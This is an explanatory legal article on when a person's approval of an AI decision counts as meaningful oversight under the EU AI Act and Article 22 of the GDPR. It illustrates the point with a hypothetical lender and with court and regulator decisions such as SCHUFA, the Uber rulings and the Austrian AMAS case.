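# Meaningful human oversight under the EU AI Act: when a person's approval of an AI decision counts

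## What EU law asks of the person who approves an AI decision

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people watch over an AI system while it is in use and can correct or stop it. Organisations often arrange it as an approval step, in which a person, called the reviewer, accepts, changes or rejects the system's output before it takes effect. Two EU laws bear on whether the approval counts. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, places duties on the organisations that build and use certain AI systems. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts important decisions about people that a machine makes alone. The AI Act's oversight duties apply only from December 2027, so courts and regulators have so far ruled on human review mainly under data protection law.

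A hypothetical lender uses an AI system to assess 600 consumer credit applications a day and recommend accepting or refusing each one. Four reviewers must confirm or change every recommendation before the lender replies to the applicant. A proper review takes eight minutes, so reviewing 150 files each would take them 20 hours a day, and most files get only a glance. The lender can truthfully tell its customers that a person approves every decision, but it can comply with one EU law while breaking another.

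### Oversight under the AI Act

The strictest duties in the AI Act concern high-risk AI systems. Some of these are products, or safety components of products, that already need an outside assessment under the product-safety laws listed in Annex I. The others are systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring of individuals. The lender's system is high-risk because it does credit scoring. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A lender that uses scoring software is a deployer, and it is also the provider if it built the software for itself.

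Having a person approve the output does not take a system out of the high-risk category. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), classification depends on the system's intended purpose, as shown by the provider's instructions, contracts and sales material. The Commission adds that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. Human approval does not change the system's intended purpose. Article 14 of the Act also has a passage on systems that only supply recommendations for people to decide on, which would be unnecessary if a human decision-maker made a system low-risk. Article 6(3) exempts some listed uses that pose no significant risk, but not systems that profile people, which include credit scoring systems.

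Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system, including its screens and controls, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use (European Commission, *Article 14*, online copy as consolidated on 27 July 2026). This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and in misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee.

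Oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" of the system. In the lender's case, the risk is that someone wrongly loses access to credit or gets credit they cannot repay. Autonomy is harder to assess. The system formally has little because it only makes recommendations, but it has a great deal in practice if reviewers confirm nearly all of them unread. A provider that knows its customers work this way would have trouble defending oversight measures designed for a system that only advises.

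The provider can meet the duty in two ways, separately or together. It can build measures into the system, for example a screen that displays the main reasons for a score. It can also identify measures for the deployer to carry out, for example that a trained credit officer examines every refusal. Paragraph 4 then names five things that the delivered system must enable its overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

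- Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice when it behaves oddly. The lender's reviewers might need to know that the model is unreliable for applicants with short credit histories.
- Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system proposes. The paragraph mentions systems that give recommendations in particular, which is the lender's case.
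- Interpret the output correctly. A score of 0.5 is of little use to someone who does not know what it measures or how other applicants score.
- Decide not to use the system in a given case, or disregard, override or reverse what it produced.
- Intervene while it is running, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

Paragraph 4 requires that reviewers be "enabled" to oversee the system. A provider that delivers clear explanations and a working override has therefore gone a long way towards satisfying it, even if the lender's reviewers never disagree with the model. The wording on automation bias is weaker still, since reviewers must be able to remain aware of the tendency but nobody has to show that they resist it.

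The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the lender's own duties. As a deployer, the lender must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and must give them the necessary support. The July 2026 amendments to the Act did not change this wording, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* confirms. This requirement is probably the part of the AI Act that best addresses the lender's problem. The article does not define "support", but a reviewer who would need 20 hours to get through one day's files can fairly claim to lack it.

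The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions for use, which gives the provider some power over the approval step. If the instructions call for a credit officer to examine every refusal, the lender must arrange that, but it can decide how to organise its staff to do so.

A deployer must monitor the system in operation. If the deployer has reason to think that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff use it as instructed, it must suspend use and inform both the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces the Act). It must also keep any system-generated logs it controls for at least six months. If the logs record when a reviewer opened and closed each file, an inspector could work out how long the reviews took. The lender must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about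 them.

Financial institutions that are subject to internal governance rules under EU financial services law meet the monitoring duty by following those rules, and they keep the logs with the documentation that financial law already requires. The requirement for competence, training, authority and support still applies in full, so a bank must assign approval to people who have all four, as any other deployer must.

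According to Inhumain's *EU AI Act Fines and Penalties*, Article 99 caps fines for high-risk breaches at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the cap is the lower figure. Under Article 85, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, a refused applicant or anyone else with grounds to believe that a company has infringed the Act may complain to the market surveillance authority. The Act also provides a right to an explanation of individual decisions based on high-risk systems.

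### Where "meaningful" comes from

Article 14 of the AI Act does not use the word "meaningful", although people writing about the Act often use the phrase "meaningful human oversight". The word comes from how data protection regulators interpret Article 22 of the GDPR.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusal of credit is a standard example. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the law permits it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on an exception must protect the people concerned, including by letting them obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

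The legal effect of human involvement therefore depends on when it happens. If a person really reviews the case before the decision takes effect, the decision is not solely automated and the restriction in Article 22 does not apply. If the machine decides alone under the contract or consent exception, a person must be available afterwards to anyone who asks. The lender believes it needs no exception because its approval step comes before the decision takes effect.

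Article 22 does not define how much a person has to do for a decision to stop being solely automated. European data protection authorities addressed this in guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), quotes their two key sentences. An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement", and its oversight of the decision must be meaningful, "rather than just a token gesture". The guidelines also expect the reviewer to be competent and to consider all the relevant data. A person who routinely applies the machine's result without any influence on it does not count as human involvement.

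This is the standard the lender has to worry about, and it is vague. The Dutch authority conceded in its draft guidance that nobody had fully defined what makes an intervention meaningful, and quoted the legal scholars Lazcoz and de Hert on how little the few existing court rulings helped. The authority wrote the guidance to try to fill this gap and published the final version on 23 July 2025, after the consultation (Digital Policy Alert, *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*). It is for organisations in every sector that use algorithms to take significant decisions about individuals, and it covers people, technology and design, process, and governance. The Dutch government's notice, *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (Digital Government, 2025), gives credit applications as one example and describes the aim as intervention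 with a practical purpose that is not merely symbolic.

In the consultation draft, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens put most weight on what the reviewer can take into account. An algorithm may draw the wrong conclusion from an empty address field when the applicant has a protected address, or read a misplaced comma as a suspiciously large sum. A person would spot either error quickly if they could look beyond the score and, if necessary, contact the applicant. The authority warned that a decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers have no room to judge which information is relevant. A screen with only a recommendation and two buttons is therefore a poor basis for the lender's review, however long the reviewer looks at it.

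Under the draft, human intervention is also less meaningful when the person merely checks a finished result from the algorithm, because the decision has in effect already been made. The authority accepts, however, that a thorough human analysis before the final decision can still be meaningful. The lender's design is therefore lawful in principle, but compliance depends on how thorough the reviewers are. They need a general grasp of how the algorithm reaches its results, enough time, and the freedom, in practice as well as on paper, to overrule it. The draft is explicitly not a checklist, and an organisation can miss some of its points without failing the test.

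In earlier advice, which the Dutch Senate published, the same authority accepted that public bodies may use algorithms to select cases for closer attention without specific legislation, as long as they have examined and countered the risk of discrimination beforehand and reassess it periodically (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024). The selection serves to direct meaningful human intervention, in which a person judges whether anything should follow for the individual. The lender's system makes that judgement as well as selecting the case, and a person then signs the result.

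The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which oversees the EU's own institutions, warned that adding a human to a decision process does not in itself produce better outcomes and is unlikely to prevent wrongful ones. Human involvement also should not be used to deflect accountability for what the system decides.

The most detailed official test comes from the UK. It has no force in the EU, but UK law grew out of the same GDPR, and the UK regulator has been working on the same question. On 5 February 2026, the UK replaced its version of Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards. Unlike the EU text, the new UK text uses the word "meaningful", defining a solely automated decision as one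 with "no meaningful human involvement".

The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, gave that phrase five criteria in draft guidance of 31 March 2026, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should:

1. assess the decision at a point where the review can actually affect the outcome;
2. be able to influence the outcome;
3. have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
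4. have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
5. take into account the data and factors on which the decision rested.

The lender meets some of these criteria. Its reviewers act before the applicant hears anything, they can change the recommendation, and they may well have the necessary authority and training. But it fails the fifth criterion, because someone who only glances at a file has not taken its contents into account. The ICO wants reviewers to apply the criteria every time they make a decision about a person, so it is not enough to do occasional spot checks or to review only some files carefully.

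In one of the draft's examples, a manager is meaningfully involved because they receive an automatic alert about an employee's lateness, review the attendance data and then decide to issue a warning. In another, a bank sets credit limits by algorithm and a person looks only when a customer objects, which does not count as meaningful involvement. Designing the system does not count either, because it happens long before any decision about a particular person. The ICO adds that profiling needs particular care because it is often too complex for reviewers to explain or challenge. Organisations should keep a record of how the human took part.

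The British text is not final. The consultation ran from 31 March to 29 May 2026 (ICO, 2026), and the ICO's *Technology* page, which lists guidance in preparation, gives winter 2026 as the date for the final version. In mid-November, the ICO's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still listed the text as forthcoming. A statutory code of practice, which British courts will have to take into account, is to follow but is unlikely to take effect before 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*.

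### Two tests that are easy to confuse

Article 14 of the AI Act concerns whether people can oversee a system effectively, while Article 22 of the GDPR concerns whether a person really took part in a particular decision. Compliance with one does not by itself show compliance with the other, even though the two articles share a good deal of vocabulary. Article 14 does not generally require anyone to approve each output. It requires confirmation of individual results, by two people, only for remote biometric identification.

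Suppose the lender's system explains each score on screen and has a working override, its documentation accurately describes the model's weak spots, and the four reviewers are well trained. There is little to object to under Article 14. But if a reviewer confirmed an applicant's refusal in 40 seconds without opening the file, the European guidelines would very likely treat that refusal as a solely automated decision. Such a decision is unlawful under the GDPR unless one of the three exceptions covers it and the lender has the matching safeguards in place. A lender that relied on its approval step to stay outside Article 22 has probably not established an exception or prepared the safeguards.

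The gap is wider still if the lender drops the approval step and instead has one supervisor who watches the refusal rate on a dashboard and can halt the system when something looks wrong. Article 14 allows this form of human oversight where it is proportionate to the risk, but under Article 22 each of the 600 daily decisions would be solely automated.

It can go the other way too. Imagine that the software arrives with no explanation of its scores, no information about its limitations and no means of stopping it. The lender's credit officers distrust it and assess every application afresh from the applicant's documents. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens noted that reviewers without insight into an algorithm would essentially have to redo the whole evaluation, and these officers do just that. There is a strong case that a person takes each decision, so that Article 22 does not restrict it. The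 provider has still breached Article 14, because it supplied a high-risk system that nobody can properly oversee. (A British lender would have a harder time, since the ICO's draft expects the reviewer to understand the system's logic as well.)

So the lender needs documents about the system and the people for the AI Act (instructions, training records and a description of who may override what), and records of individual cases for the GDPR, such as the information the reviewer opened, the length of the review and the reasons for the outcome. The AI Act documents can be complete even if the lender has no records of individual cases.

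EU law goes further for people who find work through digital platforms, such as drivers and couriers. Under Article 10 of the 2024 Platform Work Directive, a human being must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write this into national law. The rule lacks the exceptions for contract and consent in Article 22 of the GDPR, so a platform cannot have its software close accounts and offer human review afterwards. Article 22 already applies to these companies, and *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) connects it with an €825 million fine on Uber.

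Many approval steps fall outside all of these rules. For example, a hypothetical company whose AI agent proposes 2,000 supplier payments a day is not using a high-risk system, and a payment to another company is not normally a decision about a person. The company may have excellent reasons to have someone approve the larger payments, but neither Article 14 nor Article 22 requires it.

### The position in December 2026

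The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which the European Parliament and the Council of the EU signed on 8 July, postponed them. It is now Regulation 2026/1744, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The duties will start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, including the lender's, and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Nobody can fine the lender for breaching Article 26 before 2 December 2027, but Article 22 of the GDPR already applies.

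The Act covers a high-risk system already in use before a cut-off date only if its design changes significantly after that date. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May gave the date as 2 August 2026, but they came out before the postponement became law. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. It is risky for a lender to rely on this exemption, since a scoring model may lose it if the provider keeps redeveloping the model.

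The legislators gave two reasons for the postponement: national authorities were being set up slowly, and the technical standards meant to turn the Act's general requirements into specifications for providers were late. The lack of standards is a particular problem for human oversight, because an engineer cannot test whether a system is "effectively overseen" without a more detailed definition. The same regulation also softened a duty on all providers and deployers, including the company with the supplier payments. Article 4 used to require them to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, and it now requires them to take measures that support its development. The separate duty under Article 26 to ensure that reviewers are trained is as strict as before.

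Official guidance on Article 14 is still to come. The European Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026 cover only which systems are high-risk. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act with final authority. The Commission has promised further guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of providers and deployers, which will probably explain what reviewers have to do.

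Article 22 may also change, because a second part of the Digital Omnibus would amend the GDPR. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 would let a company use the contract exception even where a person could have taken the decision, so more lenders could automate openly and stop pretending that a person reviews the decisions. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the governments had agreed their negotiating position on the data protection changes. That position is not law, so for now the lender must work with Article 22 as it stands. Parliament had yet to adopt its own position a week later, as The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reported. Once it does, the two institutions must negotiate a common text.

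None of these texts, including Article 14, sets how many cases a reviewer may approve in a day or how many seconds a review must last. The six-month period in Article 26 is for keeping logs, and the 48-hour period is for authorising certain police uses of biometric identification. The British criteria are all qualitative. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens wrote in its draft that there is no ideal unit of time because the time a reviewer needs depends on the context, although less time makes the intervention less meaningful. The lender's eight minutes are therefore its own estimate of a proper review, and it must be able to defend both the estimate and any decision that took much less time.

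## How courts and regulators have judged human review

No EU text specifies how much a reviewer must do, so the decided cases are the best guide to what counts as a real review. All of them concern data protection law, mainly Article 22 of the GDPR, because the AI Act's oversight duties do not apply yet. The two leading disputes began with requests for information. Article 15 of the GDPR lets a person ask for the logic behind an automated decision, and a company can resist by saying that someone else, or one of its own employees, made the decision. The court then has to find out what that person did.

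### A score that settles the outcome

SCHUFA, a German credit information agency, uses statistical methods to estimate how likely people are to meet their payment commitments, and supplies the scores to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ after SCHUFA had sent it an unfavourable assessment. When she asked SCHUFA to explain the assessment, it gave her the score and a general account of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of Hesse declined to act on her complaint, so she sued, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice of the EU whether Article 22 covered the scoring itself.

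In its judgment of 7 December 2023 (C-634/21), the Court of Justice held that a credit agency takes an automated decision when it calculates a person's score, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. This applies even when an employee of the lender signs the refusal.

The evidence was the Wiesbaden court's general finding that a poor score leads banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. Nobody had examined how a bank employee handled OQ's file. A good score did not guarantee a loan, since the bank could still refuse for other reasons. Bank staff therefore had some influence on the outcome, but they could rarely use it to help an applicant with a poor score.

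The Court gave two main reasons. It read the word "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, and it was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation it did not have, while SCHUFA, which had the explanation, would not have to give it to her. Two companies could then avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them. The Court did not prohibit credit scoring, and it left the German court to decide whether national law provided a valid exception.

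It also did not say how much reliance counts as "strongly", which matters for the hypothetical lender with 600 applications a day. Suppose the lender buys its scores from an agency, and its reviewers change one acceptance in ten but almost never change a refusal. Judging by its overall figures, people would seem to play a real part in the decisions. But for refused applicants the score decides the outcome, as the Wiesbaden court found in its case.

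A high rate of agreement is still ambiguous evidence, because careful reviewers working with an accurate model would also confirm most of its refusals. The judgment includes no way to tell them apart from reviewers who never open the file. An organisation that wants to rely on its reviewers' independence therefore needs other evidence of it.

### Two employees who agreed, and an interview

Uber used software to look for signs of fraud, and it closed the accounts of four drivers it accused of fraud. In the Amsterdam courts, the drivers asked for an explanation of the automated decision-making. Uber replied that the decisions had not been automated, because a specialised risk team had made them. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, two members of that team had to agree before Uber deactivated anyone.

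The district court accepted this account in March 2021. It found that the decision was not solely automated because two people had made the final call. On paper, the approval step was strong, with two reviewers instead of the usual one, each of whom could veto the decision.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite result for three of the four drivers. The court asked what the two employees had contributed, and Uber could show little. WageIndicator's *April 2023* records that the drivers received a notice of deactivation and had no personal contact with the company. Uber also had not explained what qualifications and knowledge the employees had. The court concluded that Uber had not shown their involvement to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* describes the ruling as a rejection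 of Uber's attempt to rely on a human in the loop.

The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber said it had interviewed him in person before closing his account, and he did not dispute this. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the court therefore found it sufficiently plausible that a person had really intervened.

This is a fairly low bar. The court relied on the undisputed fact that an interview had taken place beforehand, and an interview can be as much of a formality as a click. The interview mattered because it was the only evidence that someone at Uber had dealt with the driver individually and given him a chance to provide information the software did not have. The ruling should therefore not be read as a duty to interview everyone. For the other three drivers, a dated note showing that an employee had checked the driver's trips against his explanation might have been sufficient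 evidence.

For those three, Uber had to explain how the automated decisions worked. Uber had argued that disclosing details of its anti-fraud processes would reveal trade secrets and help drivers evade those processes, but the court did not accept secrecy as a reason to withhold what the drivers needed to understand the decisions. In October 2023, a court ruled that Uber had failed to comply, and Uber had to pay €584,000 in penalties. A company that cannot substantiate its human review may therefore have to disclose how its automated system works.

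In related rulings, the Court of Appeal also treated some other processes as automated decisions, including assigning rides and calculating prices. The foundation WIE International has since brought a collective claim against Uber over both. It argues that Uber breaches Article 22 when its software sets a driver's pay for each ride and chooses which driver gets the offer. A person could not realistically approve every such decision while the customer waits, so Uber is unlikely to respond by adding an approval step.

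### The adviser with the last word

The most useful case for organisations that want to defend their reviewers comes from Austria. The public employment service, the AMS, developed a model called AMAS that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work from data such as age, sex, education, health limitations and employment history. It sorted people into groups with high, medium and low prospects, and their group would influence the support they got. An adviser would see the result and make the final decision. The AMS relied on instructing and training advisers not to accept the result without question.

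In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority banned the AMS from using the model starting in January 2021. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban in December 2020, partly because it accepted that the advisers, and not the model, would make the decisions.

The Supreme Administrative Court set this ruling aside on 21 December 2023, two weeks after SCHUFA. It reasoned that even when an adviser formally makes the final decision, the calculation can itself be the automated decision if advisers' decisions depend on the calculated prospects to a decisive extent. The lower court had not established whether they would, so it had to reconsider the case.

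The second time, the Federal Administrative Court found that the advisers' involvement was substantive. The AMS therefore won on the point that Uber had lost, although both organisations had made much the same claim, that trained staff take the final decision.

The difference is partly due to the job. An employment adviser usually talks to the jobseeker and hears things that are not in the data, such as an upcoming job offer or a health problem that has cleared up. The jobseeker's group is one input into a conversation about what to do next. Uber's software flagged drivers as suspicious, and the risk team had to confirm or reject each flag without speaking to the driver. The lender's reviewers do work much more like the risk team's.

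The Austrian result is still weaker support than it looks. The ban came before the planned nationwide launch, so there was no long record of advisers using the scores under everyday pressure. After a system has run for three years, the organisation will have files that show what happened, not just the instructions and training that show what it intended, and a court or regulator can ask for those files. If they show advisers following the model in nearly every case after a two-minute conversation, good instructions probably will not help the organisation much.

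### Refusals within a minute and refusals without reasons

Sometimes the speed of a decision is the best evidence of how it was reviewed. In a case the Austrian data protection authority decided in 2025, an applicant received a refusal within about a minute, based on an assessment by the Austrian credit information agency KSV1870. The authority applied the reasoning in SCHUFA to the agency's scoring. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* lists the case among several recent ones under Article 22 and reports that the authority ruled the automated credit indicators unlawful.

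It is very hard to believe that an employee received the application, looked at anything besides the score, thought about it and sent a refusal within one minute, although one minute is not a legal minimum. Claimants in the United States have drawn the same inference from review times of seconds per case. The lender should expect this argument if its logs show that employees confirmed refusals in 40 seconds. It could reply that some files are easy, which may be true for an applicant with no income and three unpaid loans, but it would have to show from the files that the quick decisions were the easy ones.

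PPC Land also mentions an August 2026 ruling in which a Berlin court upheld a regulator's order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on potential customers before visiting the site. An employee who visits only the customers who passed the check is no safeguard for those who failed it. The same is true of many recruitment processes in which managers carefully interview everyone on a software-generated shortlist but never meet the rejected candidates.

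In September 2025 the Hamburg data protection authority announced a fine of €492,000 against a financial company whose automated system had refused credit card applications from several customers despite their good credit standing. The company did not use human review as a defence. The authority penalised it for failing to inform customers and adequately explain the refusals when they asked, but reduced the fine because the company had cooperated and improved its processes.

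The Hamburg case did not involve human review, but it matters to anyone thinking of dropping an empty approval step and relying openly on an exception to Article 22. Doing so can be lawful, and it is more honest than having people click through 150 files a day, but the company then needs to be able to explain each refusal. Asking employees for their reasons is also a fair test of an approval step, because someone who can only repeat the score probably did not decide much.

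### The fine of nearly €825 million

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority penalised Uber for deactivating people without human review. The authority found that no one had looked at these cases, not even Uber's risk team.

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained in France on behalf of 171 Uber drivers. The case passed to the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there. CNIL, the French authority, worked with its Dutch counterpart throughout. According to CNIL's statement *Automated decisions* (2026), the fine covers temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and both temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in all of them.

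The software tracked drivers' behaviour and ratings between 2018 and 2022. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, it suspended drivers whom it flagged for, among other things, making detours to inflate the fare or accepting trips they did not mean to complete. Both kinds of flag can easily be wrong. A detour may be due to a closed road, and a person who checked the map or called the driver might have found that out before the driver lost a day's income.

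Whether a suspension is serious enough for Article 22 used to be open to argument. In 2021 the Amsterdam district court held that a temporary automatic block was not significant because it had no lasting effect. The Dutch authority has now taken the stricter view that a driver who cannot accept rides loses income for as long as the block lasts. An organisation that blocks an account or freezes a payment to a person "pending review" should not assume that the review makes the block harmless.

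Uber pointed out that drivers could contest its decisions, but this did not help because the deactivation had already taken effect. According to *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026), the decisive point was that no human assessed the case before the driver was affected. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said that a human being should have looked at these decisions "first".

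Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations* explains that an appeal is a legal remedy against a decision and does not change how the decision was made. Kaamel notes that the authority did not say in its announcement whether Uber had invoked an exception to Article 22 or how the authority had assessed one. The fine therefore does not establish that automatic suspensions are always unlawful.

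Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) concludes that a human must remain available to step in when people feel the automation is unfair. This advice helps only a company that already has an exception.

Uber's appeals were probably weak even as a remedy. Newman (2026), in *Uber fined €825m by Dutch privacy watchdog over driver deactivations*, reports that drivers got too little information about the reasons for the automated decisions to understand and challenge them. The authority also found that Uber had not properly informed drivers about these decisions, and the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* lists breaches of both Article 22 and the duty to inform in Article 13.

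The fine was exactly €824,990,000. European regulators calculate fines by a common method with a ceiling of 4% of worldwide annual turnover, and the Dutch authority started from Uber's 2025 turnover of about €44.5 billion. PPC Land calculates that the ceiling was roughly €1.78 billion and that the fine was about 1.85% of turnover, a little under half the maximum. The public summary does not break the fine down between the automated decisions and the missing information. Because the authority used turnover from 2025, Uber's growth after the practice ended in 2022 increased the fine.

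Uber disputes the facts and the amount of the fine. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. It also argued that few drivers were affected, saying it had deactivated 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes the fraud suspensions and covers only one of the relevant years, so it does not show how many people lost income. In a statement quoted in WPXI's *Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions*, the company said that the authority had examined policies Uber gave up years ago, and that it now provides human reviews and appeals.

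Whether an Uber employee examined each permanent deactivation is still disputed, and the answer matters. If Uber can show that one did, the argument will shift to the quality of that examination, as it did in Amsterdam in 2023. Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making* already describes the case as one about the quality of review, and reports that the authority said a review must be effective and able to change the outcome. According to CNIL, there was no review to assess, so an organisation with a hurried approval step can learn less from the fine than its size suggests.

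Uber has appealed, and Newman expects that the appeals could take several years. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis which found that courts had annulled, or companies were contesting, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far. Whatever happens to Uber's fine, drivers may bring their own claims. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, told Reuters that it was preparing a class action for compensation.

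### Missing proof and proof of a sham

Only the 2026 fine rests on a finding that nobody intervened. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that its two employees did more than approve cases without scrutiny. Even if they had investigated each driver carefully, Uber would still have lost, because it had given the court no evidence that they did.

The Austrian ruling of December 2023 also concerned missing facts, but there they were missing from the lower court's findings, and the AMS could still win. In SCHUFA, the Court of Justice relied on a general finding about how banks behave. In the KSV1870 case, a time of about a minute made a real review implausible, even though no one had watched an employee at work.

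This pattern is hard on organisations, but they can see what happens inside a credit department or risk team, while an applicant or driver cannot. Article 5(2) of the GDPR also requires an organisation to be able to demonstrate that it complies with the data protection principles. It would make little sense to let a company win because its records are too sparse to show what its staff did.

The lender would have a weak defence if a refused applicant sued. It could name four trained employees and produce a written procedure and a confirmation for every file. Uber had roughly the same evidence in 2023, as well as a second employee on each case, and still lost to three drivers.

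### How far this carries over to Article 14

No court has applied Article 14 of the AI Act to a human review, and the cases above are not precedents for it. Judges will probably still use some of the reasoning from those cases, because they will hear similar excuses.

In SCHUFA and the AMAS case, the courts considered how people used, or would use, their power to overrule the system, not just whether they had it. This reasoning fits the deployer's duty in Article 26 better than Article 14, which requires only that overriding be possible. A court that follows these data protection cases would be unlikely to accept authority that exists only in a job description.

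SCHUFA may also affect providers, because the Court made the supplier's own legal position depend on how its customers used the score. After the ruling, a provider of credit scores can hardly claim under Article 14 that it could not foresee that busy lenders would follow its scores. How much the provider must do about this is a separate question. It can display the reasons for a score and warn about overreliance, but it cannot hire more reviewers for its customers.

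Other parts do not carry over, as Uber's software for deactivating drivers shows. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that decide on ending work relationships or evaluate workers' performance, so similar software could be high-risk from December 2027. But it would first have to be an AI system, and a fixed rule that closes any account below a certain rating may not be one. Article 22 makes no such distinction. PPC Land observes that it depends on whether the output has a consequence for a person, whatever the technology is called.

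If the software did fall under the AI Act, the timing that failed under the GDPR would not necessarily breach Article 14, which lets people oversee a system while it runs. Article 14 also has no direct counterpart to contact with the driver. An authority applying it would ask whether the people in charge could notice that the fraud detector was misreading road closures and could stop it.

A lender may also have to prove how it reviewed a decision years after making it. The French drivers complained in 2020 about practices that went back to 2018, and the fine came in 2026. A lender that deletes its logs after the AI Act's six-month minimum may comply with that Act but have no evidence left when someone challenges a refusal under the GDPR. It needs to keep evidence of its reviews for longer and justify how long it does so, because the GDPR also limits how long it may keep personal data.

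| Fact | How it counted in the cases | Counterpart in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Timing before effect | Uber fine: drivers lost access before anyone looked. Amsterdam 2023: the fourth driver's interview came before deactivation. | No general rule. Article 14 also allows oversight while the system runs. |
| Authority used in practice | SCHUFA: a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. AMAS: the adviser's formal last word did not settle the matter. | Article 14 requires a usable override, and Article 26 requires reviewers with authority. |
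| Information beyond the score | SCHUFA: the lender could not explain what lay behind the score. KSV1870: a minute left no realistic time to consider anything else. | Article 14 requires that reviewers can interpret the output. It does not list what else they must read. |
| Contact with the person | Amsterdam 2023: an interview saved one decision, and the lack of contact counted against Uber in three. | None in Article 14. |
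| Training | Amsterdam 2023: Uber did not make clear what its reviewers knew. AMAS: the AMS relied on training and instructions. | Article 26 requires competence and training. |
| Records | Amsterdam 2023: Uber could not show what its two employees had contributed. | Deployers must keep the system logs they control for at least six months. |

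## Deciding which decisions a person must approve

An organisation that may have to prove its reviews years later should first settle which outputs need one. Many companies begin with a sum of money above which somebody must sign, or with the number of reviewers they happen to have. It is safer to begin with the outputs:

1. List every output that leads to an action.
2. Ask whether each output is a significant decision about a person.
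3. Rate the harm a wrong output would do, and whether anyone could undo it.
4. Choose no approval, one reviewer or two.

The legal question comes first because it limits the choice of reviewers. A company that risks only its own money can weigh the cost of a review against the losses it prevents. Data protection law gives the company much less freedom to do this when an output is a significant decision about a person.

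### Which outputs are decisions about people

The list should cover each kind of output separately because one system can produce several. The AI agent that proposes 2,000 supplier payments a day may also update suppliers' bank details and hold back invoices that look fraudulent, and a mistake in each task has different consequences. The list should also include results that no employee normally looks at, such as the applicants a recruitment filter screens out. After the SCHUFA judgment, it should also include scores that the people who receive them nearly always follow.

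The UK draft guidance offers the most practical test for the items on the list. The ICO counts an output as a decision if it is a conclusion, reached by analysing personal information, that may influence what happens to someone or engage their rights. A lettings platform's software makes such a decision when it weighs someone's rental history, landlord ratings and payment behaviour and then blocks a lease. A payment system that accepts only certain cards does not, because it is applying a simple rule that people at the business have already set.

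EU organisations should be careful about relying on the exclusion for simple rules. When the Dutch authority fined Uber, it treated deactivating drivers for low ratings as automated decision-making, even though this looks much like a simple rule.

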